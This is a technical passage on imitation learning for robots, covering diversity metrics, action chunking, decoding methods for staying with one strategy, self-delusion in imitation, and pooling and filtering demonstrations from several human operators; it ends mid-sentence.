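To check whether a policy has kept the demonstrated strategies, researchers need demonstrations with known strategies and a way to recognise each one in the policy's behaviour. *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (Jia, Blessing and colleagues, 2024) provides both in D3IL, a set of simulated tasks with human demonstrations spread about evenly over the labelled strategies. In Aligning, for example, the robot can push a hollow box from the inside or the outside. In Pushing, it can move two blocks to two targets in four ways.

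Their main measure is entropy. If $\pi(\beta)$ is the share of runs that use strategy $\beta$, and there are $B$ strategies, then

$$H = -\sum_{\beta} \pi(\beta)\,\log_B \pi(\beta).$$

The value is 0 when every run uses the same strategy and 1 when all strategies are equally common. With two strategies, a 90/10 split gives 0.47.

A deterministic policy can still score 1 if it pushes from the inside at half the starting positions and from the outside at the rest. Jia, Blessing and colleagues therefore also calculate the entropy over repeated runs from the same start and average it over many starts, which gives a deterministic policy a score of 0. The Kitchen results combined runs from different starts, so they show that regression completed the chores in various orders, but not that it could vary the order from the same start.

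On two of the D3IL tasks, success and variety ranked the policies differently:

| Policy | Aligning: success | Aligning: entropy | Pushing: success | Pushing: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with a transformer | 83% | 0 | 86% | 0 |
| Latent-variable policy (ACT) | 89% | 0.03 | 95% | 0.07 |
| Behavior Transformer | 65% | 0.54 | 72% | 0.79 |
| Diffusion with action chunks | 85% | 0.75 | 92% | 0.86 |

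ACT had the highest success rate on both tasks but showed almost no variety in its behaviour. Diffusion succeeded nearly as often and kept far more of the demonstrated behaviour, though judged by success alone, ACT would still be the better choice. In the same study, adding denoising steps made diffusion policies much more varied with little change in success.

Entropy should be read alongside a success rate, because random failures can look like variety. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) found that an ordinary diffusion policy had competitive entropy on the third block of a D3IL stacking task, but suggests that its actions may simply have been random, since it seldom stacked even two blocks. High entropy is also the wrong target when demonstrators favour one strategy, so *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) made unbalanced versions of the D3IL datasets to test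 whether a policy reproduces each strategy's share of the demonstrations.

A very low success rate can be a sign of harmful averaging, but many other faults also cause one. A high rate shows that the policy usually found something that works, but not how many strategies it kept. In D3IL's Avoiding task, the robot always starts from the same point and can take any of 24 routes past six obstacles. Regression with a transformer succeeded 83% of the time on average over six training runs, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. Those figures would result if five of the trained policies always succeeded and the sixth always failed, so each successful policy had probably learned only one route. A diffusion policy succeeded 93% of the time with an entropy of 0.90. The ten-point difference in success does not reflect how many more routes the diffusion policy kept.

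## Keeping to one strategy through a whole task

A policy can reproduce the demonstrators' choices in the right proportions at every moment and still crash, because passing an obstacle takes many small steering movements in the same direction. Suppose half the drivers pass on the left and half on the right, and a car needs five movements in one direction to get clear. If the policy samples each movement independently, all five go the same way with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 1/16$, so the car switches direction partway in 15 out of 16 runs.

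More generally, if a share $p$ of drivers go left and the policy makes $m$ independent draws, the draws all agree with probability $p^m + (1-p)^m$. Drawing several movements together makes $m$ smaller:

| How the policy draws five movements | All agree, 50/50 split | All agree, 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate draws | 6% | 9% |
| Two chunks, of three and two | 50% | 52% |
| One chunk of five | 100% | 100% |

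The loss for single actions cannot detect this fault because it averages over separate pairs of situation and action, regardless of their order. Datres and colleagues note that chunks retain a dependence between successive actions that the separate pairs lack.

A car's movements usually reveal which route it is on, but the calculation assumes they never do. Suppose the recorded cars start at various points across the lane, so that position reveals the route only once a car is three steps from the centre. Starting from the centre, a driver who has picked a side gets there in three steps. A policy that draws each step at 50/50 moves back and forth, taking nine steps on average, and in 9 runs out of 16 it has not got there after five. Drawing three steps at once is enough to prevent this, because the first chunk takes the car to a place where all the recordings continue the same way.

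### Action chunks and the Push-T comparison

In *receding-horizon* execution, the policy predicts a chunk, the robot executes only the first part of it, and the policy then predicts again from a new observation. The number of actions executed before each new prediction is the *execution horizon*. In *Diffusion Policy*, an execution horizon of 8 actions worked best on most tasks.

In the paper's Push-T example, the diffusion policy used both sides of the block across runs but kept to one side within each run. The mixture density and energy policies favoured one side. The Behavior Transformer failed to commit to either side, which the paper attributes to its drawing each action separately. The example shows 40-step runs from one starting position, so it doesn't measure how common this failure is.

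Chunks alone cannot explain the diffusion policy's consistency. With 8 actions per chunk, 40 steps take five chunks, and five independent draws would all give the same direction round the block only 1 time in 16. More likely, the first chunk took the robot far enough round the block for its position to determine the direction of the later chunks.

A policy that draws one action at a time can still keep to one strategy. Shafiullah and colleagues report that the Behavior Transformer kept to one plan over long stretches of the block-pushing task, while some of the other policies kept switching. The Behavior Transformer's recent observations can show which block the arm is approaching, which can help it continue with the same plan.

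Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of chunk length on ACT. Average success on two simulated tasks rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100, then dipped slightly at 200 and 400. Keeping to one strategy explains only part of this rise, because half of the results came from policies trained on scripted demonstrations, which did not vary in strategy. Chunking also reduces the number of predictions over which errors can build up, and it helps with pauses in the demonstrations. A motionless arm looks the same however long it has been still, so a policy that outputs one action at a time may stop at a pause and never resume.

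### Longer chunks respond more slowly

A robot that executes a chunk of actions without taking new observations cannot respond to anything unexpected until the chunk ends. ACT runs at 50 actions per second, so a chunk of 100 lasts two seconds.

Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, analyse this trade-off for policies that read little history. A longer execution horizon links each action to more earlier actions, while a shorter one lets the policy act on newer observations. They prove that the longer horizon is better in a predictable environment if the experts' strategies vary and their past still influences the present. The shorter one is better when events are hard to predict and the distant past matters little.

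They illustrated this with a demonstrator who walks along a line of 11 positions and pauses for several steps in the middle. Each forward move has a fixed chance of failing. The table shows how far each policy's distribution of pauses was from the demonstrator's (lower is better).

| Chance that a move fails | Horizon 1 | Horizon 3 | Horizon 5 | Horizon 7 | Horizon 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.03 | 2.07 | 1.54 | 1.06 | 0.00 |
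| 20% | 1.43 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 1.32 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 1.11 |

The best horizon therefore depends on the environment, and one tuned in a quiet laboratory may be too long elsewhere.

### Averaging overlapping chunks

Each new chunk can also make the robot jerk. To smooth the movement, Zhao and colleagues run ACT at every step, so that several chunks contain a prediction for the present moment. The robot executes their weighted average, which they call a *temporal ensemble*:

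$$a_t = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, A_t[i]}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-mi}.$$

Here $A_t[i]$ is the $i$-th prediction for time $t$, counting from the oldest at $i=0$, and $m$ sets how quickly the weights fall as the predictions get newer.

Averaging the actions from different chunks can bring mode averaging back at run time, even if the policy has learned both routes perfectly. At the obstacle, if one chunk steers to −1 and another to +1 with equal weight, the car steers to 0 and crashes. Two independent samples from a policy with a 60/40 split disagree 48% of the time. With many equally weighted samples, the average approaches −0.2, which is the regression policy's output.

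ACT largely avoids this problem because it sets its latent code to zero, so similar situations produce similar chunks. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, averaging raised ACT's success rate by 3.3 percentage points but lowered that of VINN, which retrieves recorded actions from similar situations. They suggest that averaging mainly smooths out a network's prediction errors, which retrieved actions do not have.

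Averaging is riskier with policies that sample their chunks. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) built 12 simulated tasks with movements such as throwing, catching and balancing. They trained six experts for each task, switched experts between recorded runs, and trained a flow-matching policy on the pooled data. Averaging overlapping chunks performed poorly on this benchmark even when the policy responded without delay, which they attribute to the multimodal data.

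### Selecting a chunk that continues the last one

Bidirectional decoding, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, selects among chunks instead of averaging them. At every step it samples a batch of chunks, typically 16, and scores each in two ways. The *backward* score measures how far the new chunk departs from the one selected a step earlier, over the $l$ actions where they overlap:

$$L_B = \sum_{\tau=0}^{l-1} \rho^{\tau}\, \big\|a^{(t)}_{t+\tau} - a^{(t-1)}_{t+\tau}\big\|.$$

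The superscript gives the time of the prediction, and $\rho$, set to 0.5, reduces the weight of actions further ahead. The *forward* score favours chunks that resemble other samples from the trained policy and differ from samples from an early, poorly trained version. The robot executes the first action of the chunk with the best total, then repeats the process.

The method works only if at least one sample continues the current strategy. If the strategy has a 40% share, a batch of 16 will almost certainly contain one. If it has a 5% share and the situation does not yet reveal the route, the chance is only 56%, so rare strategies are harder to maintain.

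Bidirectional decoding improved diffusion policies' performance by 32% across seven simulated tasks, compared with drawing a new chunk at every step. Adding averaging raised the gain to 46%, which makes sense because averaging does less harm once successive chunks follow the same strategy.

The comparison is generous, though, because drawing a new chunk at every step invites switching. Liu and colleagues also tested VQ-BeT, a later transformer policy, on Push-T with different amounts of noise added to the robot's actions:

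| How the robot uses the chunks | No noise | Noise 1.0 | Noise 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executes a chunk, then predicts again | 64.0% | 26.9% | 13.0% |
| Draws a new chunk at every step | 48.9% | 38.3% | 29.5% |
| Averages overlapping chunks at every step | 52.6% | 35.7% | 18.4% |
| Uses bidirectional decoding at every step | 54.4% | 45.3% | 31.7% |

Without noise, simply executing each chunk worked best, and bidirectional decoding recovered only about a third of the performance lost by predicting at every step. With noise, bidirectional decoding did best. Averaging helped slightly without noise but did considerable harm at the highest noise level. Liu and colleagues suspect that successive chunks followed different strategies at that level, but the older predictions were also made before the latest disturbance, which could cause the same drop.

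Bidirectional decoding succeeded at least twice as often as the alternatives when a physical robot had to pick up a moving cup, in 20 trials per method. It roughly doubles the computing time, from 13 to 26 milliseconds per prediction with VQ-BeT.

### Predicting the next chunk while the robot moves

Large robot models are slow to produce a new chunk of actions, so the robot must either stop and wait or continue with the old chunk. If it continues, the new chunk may not follow smoothly from the old one. Black and colleagues give the example of an old chunk that goes above an obstacle and a new one that goes below it. Jumping from one to the other requires very high acceleration, while averaging them reduces the acceleration but produces poor actions.

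Their remedy, *real-time chunking*, makes the new chunk continue the old one. Suppose a chunk has 16 actions, the robot will execute 4 of them before the next chunk is ready, and the old chunk has 11 actions left. The method divides the new chunk into three parts:

1. It fixes the first 4 actions to those the robot is already going to execute.
2. It pulls the next 7 towards the old chunk, with a weight that falls from near 1 towards 0.
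3. It generates the last 5 freely, since the old chunk does not reach that far.

At each denoising step, the method estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one and adjusts the flow to reduce the weighted difference. This resembles filling in a missing part of an image to match its surroundings. Fixing only the first few actions often let the new chunk switch strategies, so the method also uses the later ones.

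In the simulated tasks, real-time chunking outperformed bidirectional decoding, by a wider margin as the delay grew. Black and colleagues then tested it with the robot model π0.5 on six two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and folding laundry. They ran 480 trials, some with an extra delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds. The added delay did not reduce the rate at which real-time chunking completed the tasks, but it steadily slowed a robot that stopped between chunks. At both added delays, averaging made the robot oscillate strongly enough to trigger its protective stop.

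Real-time chunking also completed tasks faster than the stop-and-wait method even without counting the waiting time, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes. The trials measured progress and speed, not changes of strategy, so they do not show how much of the gain came from keeping to one strategy. The robot also cannot respond to new observations during the fixed actions. The method adds delay, taking 97 milliseconds per chunk instead of 76.

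Later methods move this adjustment into training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* that a policy can still switch strategies under real-time chunking because it never learned to continue a chunk. Their method, Legato, trains the network to generate actions from a mixture of noise and known actions, with mostly known actions at the start of the chunk. On five tasks with physical robots, it improved smoothness and completion time by about 10% over real-time chunking. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) also adapts the policy during training, which adds no computation when the robot runs.

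### Remembering earlier actions

A policy can also stay consistent by remembering what it has done. If its input includes its past actions, it can learn that drivers who began by steering left continued to steer left. The probability of a whole run is then

$$p(a_1, \dots, a_5) = p(a_1)\, p(a_2 \mid a_1) \cdots p(a_5 \mid a_1, \dots, a_4).$$

At the obstacle, the policy's first action goes left 60% of the time, and its later actions always keep to the same side as the first. Each run therefore stays on one side even though the policy samples one action at a time, and the split across runs remains 60/40. Language models keep a text consistent in much the same way, by conditioning each new word on the words before it.

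Memory has been less reliable in robots, where demonstrations are scarce. Liu, Hamid and colleagues trained diffusion policies on Push-T with different lengths of observation history. Extending the history from 2 steps to 6 improved performance, but extending it to 10 or more reduced it, probably because the network learned accidental patterns. Successive actions in a recording are also often similar, so a network may learn to repeat its last action instead of responding to the situation. Extending the action chunks improved performance more dependably than extending the history.

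### When a policy treats its own actions as evidence

Memory keeps the car on one route when the drivers' choice was only a habit. But it can mislead the policy when the experts acted on information that the policy lacks. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error *self-delusion* in *Shaking the foundations*.

In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns, correctly, that the box the expert opens always contains the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true probability is still one half. It makes this mistake because it treats its own guess as the expert's informed choice.

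A second example shows how the error can persist even when the model receives the results of its actions as input. One of five levers pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. The model initially assigns each lever a 20% probability of being the best. Suppose it pulls lever 3 and wins nothing.

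Let $\theta$ be the best lever, $a$ the lever pulled and $o$ the result. A model that treats its action as the expert's updates its belief by

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

For lever 3, the product is $0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.03$. For each of the other four levers, it is $0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.015$. The model's probability that lever 3 is best therefore rises from 20% to $0.03/0.09$, or 33%, even though the pull lost.

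The correction is to treat the model's action as an *intervention*, written $do(a)$, which means an action that carries no information about its hidden causes. The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ then drops out:

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The belief in lever 3 now falls to 8%, as it should after a loss. The gap widens if the model keeps pulling the same lever and losing:

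| Losses in a row on lever 3 | Belief in lever 3, own actions as evidence | Belief in lever 3, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls with each rule. Without the correction, two of the three runs settled mainly on a wrong lever. In one of them, the policy pulled that lever 19 times and won only 5. With the correction, the policy tried several levers in all three runs and was mostly pulling the best one by the end. In effect, the corrected policy draws a lever according to its current beliefs, then acts as the expert would if that lever were the best.

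But the same correction can stop the policy from keeping to one strategy when the hidden cause is only a habit. If $\theta$ is a driver's preferred side and the car's own steering provides no evidence about it, the policy's belief stays at 60/40 and each new movement is an independent draw. Five movements then all go to the same side only 9% of the time. The policy could avoid this by drawing a preferred side once and keeping it for the whole run, but if $\theta$ is a hidden fact about the world, it should keep revising its belief as results come in. Choosing correctly between the two requires knowing why the experts acted as they did, which the recordings alone often do not show.

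Ortega and colleagues also describe how to train a network to make the correction. The network acts, and at each step an expert who knows the hidden fact gives the action they would take. Training raises the probability the network assigns to that action, but the run continues from the network's own action, so the network learns what to do after actions that were only guesses. Engineers already ask experts for such labels to stop errors building up, but here the labels are necessary even for a perfect network with unlimited recordings.

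Recordings alone are not enough because they can't be used once the network chooses differently from the expert. Another recording might begin with the network's choice, but the hidden fact may have been different in that run. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of training from recordings alone, which requires assumptions about what the expert knew. The error does little harm when the observations soon reveal the hidden fact, because the network then has real evidence to act on.

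## What happens when several people's demonstrations are pooled

A robot may need thousands of demonstrations, more than one person can easily record. Adding people provides more data, but their strategies conflict and their skill varies. The 1992 flight study avoided the problem by training a separate autopilot for each pilot, so each autopilot had about a third of the data.

### One proficient operator against six of mixed skill

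Mandlekar and colleagues measured the effect of pooling demonstrations in simulated robot arm tasks. One dataset had 200 demonstrations of each task from a single experienced operator. The other had 300 of each task, 50 from each of six operators, of whom two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced.

The researchers trained six kinds of policy on each dataset. Plain cloning uses only the current situation, the recurrent policy also uses recent ones, and the hierarchical policy first predicts a situation to aim for and then the actions to reach it. BCQ and CQL are offline reinforcement learning methods, which learn from recorded successes and failures without any practice by the robot. IRIS adds offline reinforcement learning to a policy that uses history. Each cell below gives the success rate with the single operator's data, then with the six operators' data.

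| Method | Put a can in a bin | Put a square nut on a peg | Pass a hammer between two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 95% / 86% | 79% / 53% | 17% / 11% |
| Recurrent | 100% / 100% | 84% / 78% | 71% / 65% |
| Hierarchical | 100% / 91% | 83% / 61% | 49% / 14% |
| IRIS | 100% / 93% | 79% / 53% | 41% / 11% |
| BCQ | 89% / 63% | 50% / 14% | 7% / 3% |
| CQL | 38% / 22% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |

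The hammer task needs two arms, so pairs of operators recorded it. The first figure for that task comes from two proficient people working together. On a fourth task, lifting a cube, every method except CQL succeeded every time with either dataset.

No method did better with the pooled data, even though there was more of it. The recurrent policy's performance fell least, but when it used camera images instead of exact positions, pooling lowered its success on the hammer task from 72% to 42%. Pooling may hurt performance a little more than these figures suggest, because policies trained on the pooled data had 500 steps to finish most tasks instead of 400, and 1,100 instead of 700 for the hammer task.

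Mandlekar and colleagues think the loss most likely comes from data that is both suboptimal and multimodal. Their comparison cannot separate the two, because skill and strategy changed together. Skill clearly matters, though. On the nut task, the experienced pair took 185 steps on average, the adequate pair 265 and the inexperienced pair 357, and success followed the same order:

| Demonstrations of the nut task | Plain cloning | Recurrent |
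|---|---|---|
| 100 from the experienced pair | 59% | 66% |
| 100 from the adequate pair | 27% | 45% |
| 100 from the inexperienced pair | 22% | 39% |
| 200 from the experienced and inexperienced pairs | 47% | 73% |
| 200 from the single proficient operator | 79% | 84% |

Adding the inexperienced pair's demonstrations to the experienced pair's lowered plain cloning's success rate by 12 points but raised the recurrent policy's by 7, so whether extra data does harm depends partly on the policy. Conflicting actions may also have contributed to the harm. The recurrent policy outputs a mixture of Gaussians, and when the researchers made it output a single action instead, its success rate on the pooled hammer data dropped by a relative 58%.

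### Two ways to reach for a nut

Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) studied conflicts between individual operators' demonstrations in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*. They trained a base policy on one proficient operator's demonstrations, added a batch from another operator and retrained on both. In their Round Nut task, one operator reached down and then across to the nut, while another moved across and then down. Both ways work, and people choose between them without thinking.

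Their Square Nut task reused the recordings from Mandlekar and colleagues. The base policy, trained on 50 demonstrations, succeeded 38.7% of the time. Adding 50 more demonstrations changed the success rate to 54.3%, 40.3%, 37.3% or 27.3%, depending on who recorded them. The 54.3% reflects the effect of more data from the same person, since that batch came from the operator who had recorded the base set. The best of the other three batches raised the success rate by only 1.6 percentage points. The two worst batches came from the operators in the adequate group, so lower skill may explain part of the drop.

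On Round Nut, the base policy learned from 30 demonstrations and succeeded 13.3% of the time. Adding ten demonstrations from the same operator doubled this to 26.7%, while adding ten from the operator who moved across first cut it to 7.3%. According to Gandhi and colleagues, such failures occur because the retrained policy follows the base operator for most of a run but overfits to the new operator in a few situations, which is enough to make the run fail.

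Gandhi and colleagues found that pooling also hurt two policies that might be expected to cope better with several strategies: a mixture density network with one component for each of the two operators and, separately, a recurrent network. On Square Nut, adding data from any one of the three other operators lowered the mixture network's success from 23.3% with the base data to between 10% and 15.3%, and the recurrent network's from 30.7% to about 10%. The recurrent network was trained with squared error, unlike the one that did well for Mandlekar and colleagues, and neither test included a diffusion policy.

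### Rejecting unlikely actions in familiar situations

To detect a conflict before retraining, Gandhi and colleagues score each new pair of situation and action by its compatibility with the base policy. That policy is an ensemble of five networks. If the five disagree about what to do, the situation is *novel*, and any action is welcome because the policy has something to learn. If they agree, the new action should resemble theirs:

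$$M(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 - \min\!\left(\dfrac{(\pi_{\text{base}}(s)-a)^2}{\lambda},\, 1\right) & \text{if novelty}(s) < \eta,\\[2mm] 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Novelty is the standard deviation of the five predictions. On Square Nut, the thresholds $\eta$ and $\lambda$ were 0.05 and 0.4. Setting them requires at least one demonstration already known to be incompatible.

The formula measures how closely a driver agrees with the first demonstrator, not how well they drive. Suppose an obstacle blocks everything between −0.5 and 0.5, and the first driver always passes it on the left, so all five networks steer to −1. A second driver who passes safely on the right steers to +1, which gives a squared difference of 4 and a score of 0. A third driver who steers to −0.4 hits the obstacle, but the squared difference is only 0.36 and the score is 0.1, so the filter would rank the crash above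 the safe pass on the right.

Each cell in the table gives success with all the new data, then success after Gandhi and colleagues removed the incompatible samples.

| Source of the new data | Square Nut | Round Nut | Hammer Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 38.7% | 13.3% | 24.7% |
| Operator 1 | 54.3% / 61.0% | 26.7% / 32.0% | 38.0% / 39.7% |
| Operator 2 | 40.3% / 42.0% | 22.0% / 26.7% | 33.3% / 32.7% |
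| Operator 3 | 37.3% / 42.7% | 17.3% / 18.0% | 8.0% / 12.0% |
| Operator 4 | 27.3% / 37.3% | 7.3% / 13.3% | 4.0% / 4.0% |

Filtering helped in ten of the twelve cases, though often by less than the variation between training runs. For Operator 4 on the two nut tasks, it did little more than restore the success rate from before that operator's demonstrations were added. It failed on Hammer Placement, in which the robot opens a drawer and puts a hammer inside. Adding five demonstrations from Operator 4 to a base set of 25 cut success from 24.7% to 4%, and it stayed at 4% after filtering. Discarding all five would have restored the base policy, so the filter must have kept some of the harmful samples. This may be because the filter accepts any action in a situation that is new to the base policy, and many situations are new to a policy trained on 25 demonstrations.

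### Asking people to follow one style

Filtering discards demonstrations that people have already recorded, so Gandhi and colleagues tried to collect compatible ones from the start. Participants in the guided condition watched five examples of the base operator's style. As they controlled the robot, an indicator turned green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5% of a demonstration was incompatible, the system rejected it and replayed the three worst stretches beside a similar demonstration from the base set.

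| Task | Base policy | Unguided data added | Unguided data, filtered | Guided data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round Nut (16 people) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| Hammer Placement (4 people) | 24.7% | 20.8% | 22.0% | 31.8% |
| Food plating, real robot (4 people) | 60% | 30% | not tested | 85% |

Guidance helped more than filtering did, though results varied widely between people. On Round Nut, the policies trained with guided data scored between 5.3% and 25.3%. In the other two tasks, the same four people gave unguided demonstrations first and guided ones second, so practice may account for part of the gain.

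The food-plating task, in which the robot had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate, gives the clearest sign of a clash in strategy and not just in skill. The base operator tilted the pan forwards, while some newcomers tilted it sideways. The newcomers were quicker, averaging 264 steps against the base operator's 307, yet adding five of their demonstrations halved the policy's success. In one failed run, the policy moved both sideways and forwards, apparently blending the two techniques. With guidance, newcomers slowed to 278 steps as they adopted the base operator's style.

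Participants found the guided system only slightly more demanding. The larger drawback is that everyone has to copy whoever came first. In an example from Gandhi and colleagues, if the first demonstrator pours the cereal before the milk, the system steers everyone else towards doing the same, whatever they prefer.

Written instructions are an easy way to encourage a consistent style, but they don't guarantee it. In *ALOHA Unleashed*, Zhao, Tompson and colleagues (2024) gave 35 operators detailed instructions for controlling a pair of robot arms in five tasks, including tying shoelaces. The operators' behaviour still varied a great deal.

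A third approach limits how much new people demonstrate. Gandhi and colleagues asked operators to let the Round Nut policy run and take over only when it was stuck or making a mistake, which requires someone to watch the robot throughout. Even without guidance, adding these corrections raised success from 13.3% to between 18% and 31.3%. The new operators had few chances to contradict the base operator, because the policy mostly needed help at critical moments such as picking up the nut.

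### Filtering by results

A filter can select demonstrations by how well they work instead of how familiar they look. If the failures are labelled, deleting them is simple and effective. Mandlekar and colleagues had one operator record two attempts from each of 100 starting positions, one that put a can in its bin and one that threw it outside the robot's workspace. A recurrent policy trained on all 200 attempts succeeded 70% of the time, although 100 good demonstrations are enough for it to do the task almost perfectly. Offline reinforcement learning methods did badly even with access to the success labels. IRIS succeeded 75% of the time, BCQ 45% and CQL 6%.

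Most datasets contain only successes, and some of those come from techniques that a person can manage but a robot can't. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, give the example of picking up a spoon by the edge of its head, where it easily slips out of the gripper. Their method, Demo-SCORE, finds such techniques in four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
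2. Run versions of it saved at different points in training, and mark each run as a success or a failure.
3. Train a small classifier to predict success from the robot's state, and check it on runs from a version it has not seen.
4. Discard demonstrations whose average predicted success is below a threshold, then retrain.

Filtering the demonstrations with Demo-SCORE raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points over a policy trained on all of them. Demo-SCORE does not favour the first demonstrator, so it can keep two equally reliable strategies. A rare strategy is at a disadvantage, because the first policy may carry it out badly simply from having seen few examples, and the filter then removes those examples. The method also needs trial runs on the robot, though fewer than 100 can be enough.

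Duration is a cheaper guide. Zhao, Tompson and colleagues noticed that shorter demonstrations tended to contain fewer mistakes. They took a random quarter of their recordings of hanging a shirt, and trained policies on progressively shorter demonstrations:

| Demonstrations kept | Number | Success |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,164 | 30% |
| Shortest 75% | 1,623 | 30% |
| Shortest 50% | 1,082 | 55% |
| Shortest 25% | 541 | 40% |

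If each figure comes from 20 trials, as the paper's main results do, the best and worst differ by only five successes. The dip at the end may come from having too little data, or from losing useful examples of people correcting their mistakes. Filtering by duration also penalises slow but sound strategies. In the food-plating task, it would have favoured the newcomers over the base operator, whose slower technique worked better for the policy.

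### Recording who gave each demonstration

If the data includes a label $i$ for each demonstrator, a single network can learn a separate policy $\pi(a \mid s, i)$ for each person while still using what their demonstrations have in common. Suppose one driver always goes left around the obstacle and another always goes right. Given the label, each situation has only one recorded action, so even a policy trained with squared error learns to steer to −1 for the first driver and +1 for the second. Keeping the same label for the whole run also stops the policy from switching between the drivers' strategies partway through.

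Demonstrators' names are easy to record during collection but hard to recover afterwards. They are imperfect labels for strategy, though, because one person may use several. *TRIP-Bag* (2026), which describes a portable system for controlling robot arms remotely, reports that participants doing the same task in the same place each brought the two arms together in a distinct area. But one user's preferred area also shifted between locations, largely because the height and position of the equipment changed the user's posture.

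Knowing who supplied each demonstration can also help to estimate skill. *Imitating the Imperfect* describes a network that learns to predict who supplied each action. An action scores higher if it comes mostly from people the method currently rates as skilled, and the method then uses the scores to update its ratings. The method assumes two patterns of behaviour, one optimal and one suboptimal. It can find both but cannot identify which is optimal, so an expert has to judge at least one sample.

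### Finding styles without labels

When nobody has recorded names or styles, a program can try to infer them. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, give the policy an extra input $c$, a code that stays fixed for a whole run. As in Adversarial Behavioral Cloning, the policy learns to fool a discriminator, $D$. It could do that while ignoring $c$, so a further network, $Q$, tries to guess the code from the behaviour, and the policy earns a bonus when the guess is right. The policy minimises

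$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,a) - \lambda_1 \log Q(c \mid s,a)\big] - \lambda_2 H(\pi),$$

where $D(s,a)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the behaviour is the policy's and not the experts', $\lambda_1$ sets the size of the bonus, and $H(\pi)$ rewards randomness. Apart from a constant, the average of $\log Q$ is a lower bound on the information that the behaviour carries about the code. To earn the bonus, the policy has to behave recognisably differently for each code.

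Li and colleagues tested this on unlabelled demonstrations of three circular paths. With the bonus, each code produced one of the paths. Without it, the policy still moved in circles but did not separate the three paths. Ordinary behaviour cloning drifted off course.

The method must run the policy in its environment during training, which is slow and sometimes unsafe on a physical robot. It also needs the frequency of each code in advance. If the codes are equally common but 60% of drivers go left, the policy cannot both match that share and keep the styles separate. For example, it could always go left under one code, but it would then have to go left 20% of the time under the other.

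Hsiao, Kuo and Sun (2019), in *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors*, avoid the extra runs. Their method is a latent-variable policy whose code is a category instead of a list of continuous numbers. The encoder assigns each demonstration as a whole to one category. They tested it on a simulated arm with four targets, using 600 demonstrations for each:

| Policy | Success |
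|---|---|
| Cloning without labels | 33.25% |
| Continuous code, drawn at random | 49.5% |
| Discovered categories | 98% |
| Cloning with the true labels | 100% |

Cloning without labels reached one target 98 times and the other three only 35 times combined. The discovered categories worked almost as well as the true labels, but the demonstrators were trained programs with clearly separate goals. People differ in many ways at once, and a category could just as easily reflect their speed or mistakes as their goals, so someone still has to watch what each category does before choosing one.

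The method needs enough categories, but the exact number matters less. When Hsiao and colleagues used too few, the method merged similar behaviours. When they used too many, it still found every behaviour but split some across several categories.

An even simpler method, from *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (2022), has no encoder. For each recorded action, it draws several codes, finds the one whose output is closest to that action and trains the policy on that code alone. At the obstacle, if a code's output starts slightly to the left, the code is matched with the left-hand records and training moves its output further left. Each code's output then averages only the records matched to it, much like a component of a mixture density network.

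### Does more data remove the penalty?

More recordings of the same mixture do not stop a regression policy from averaging. A policy that can represent several strategies has more to gain, because extra data gives it enough examples to learn each one. The experience of Zhao, Tompson and colleagues fits this. They collected over 26,000 demonstrations and trained diffusion policies on different shares of the shirt data:

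| Share of the data | Demonstrations | Shirt flat and centred | Shirt rotated or crumpled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,164 | 30% | 0% |
| 50% | 4,329 | 85% | 20% |
| 75% | 6,493 | 75% | 70% |
| 100% | 8,658 | 75% | 70% |

With all the data, a similar network trained with absolute error hung the crumpled shirt only 25% of the time. The researchers report that they often try regression first on a new task and switch to diffusion once many operators have contributed. Large pooled datasets can therefore produce capable policies, but these results do not show that the penalty has gone, because the researchers did not test the same number of demonstrations from one person, and diffusion can beat regression for reasons unrelated to separate strategies.

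Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* that differences in path and differences in speed need different treatment. They used AgiBot World, a collection of over a million demonstrations from trained operators on one type of robot. Different paths are often valid strategies that a policy should keep, whereas different speeds along the same path mostly make training harder, because an action chunk covers a fixed time. A slow operator's chunk ends partway along the path that a fast operator's chunk completes, so the policy gets two different targets for the same situation.

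Their remedy is to average the speeds and leave the paths alone. A network trained with squared error predicts the usual amount of movement, $\hat{v}(s)$, for each situation. For each recorded chunk of $T$ actions, the program then finds the length $L$ whose total movement $v$ is closest to that prediction,

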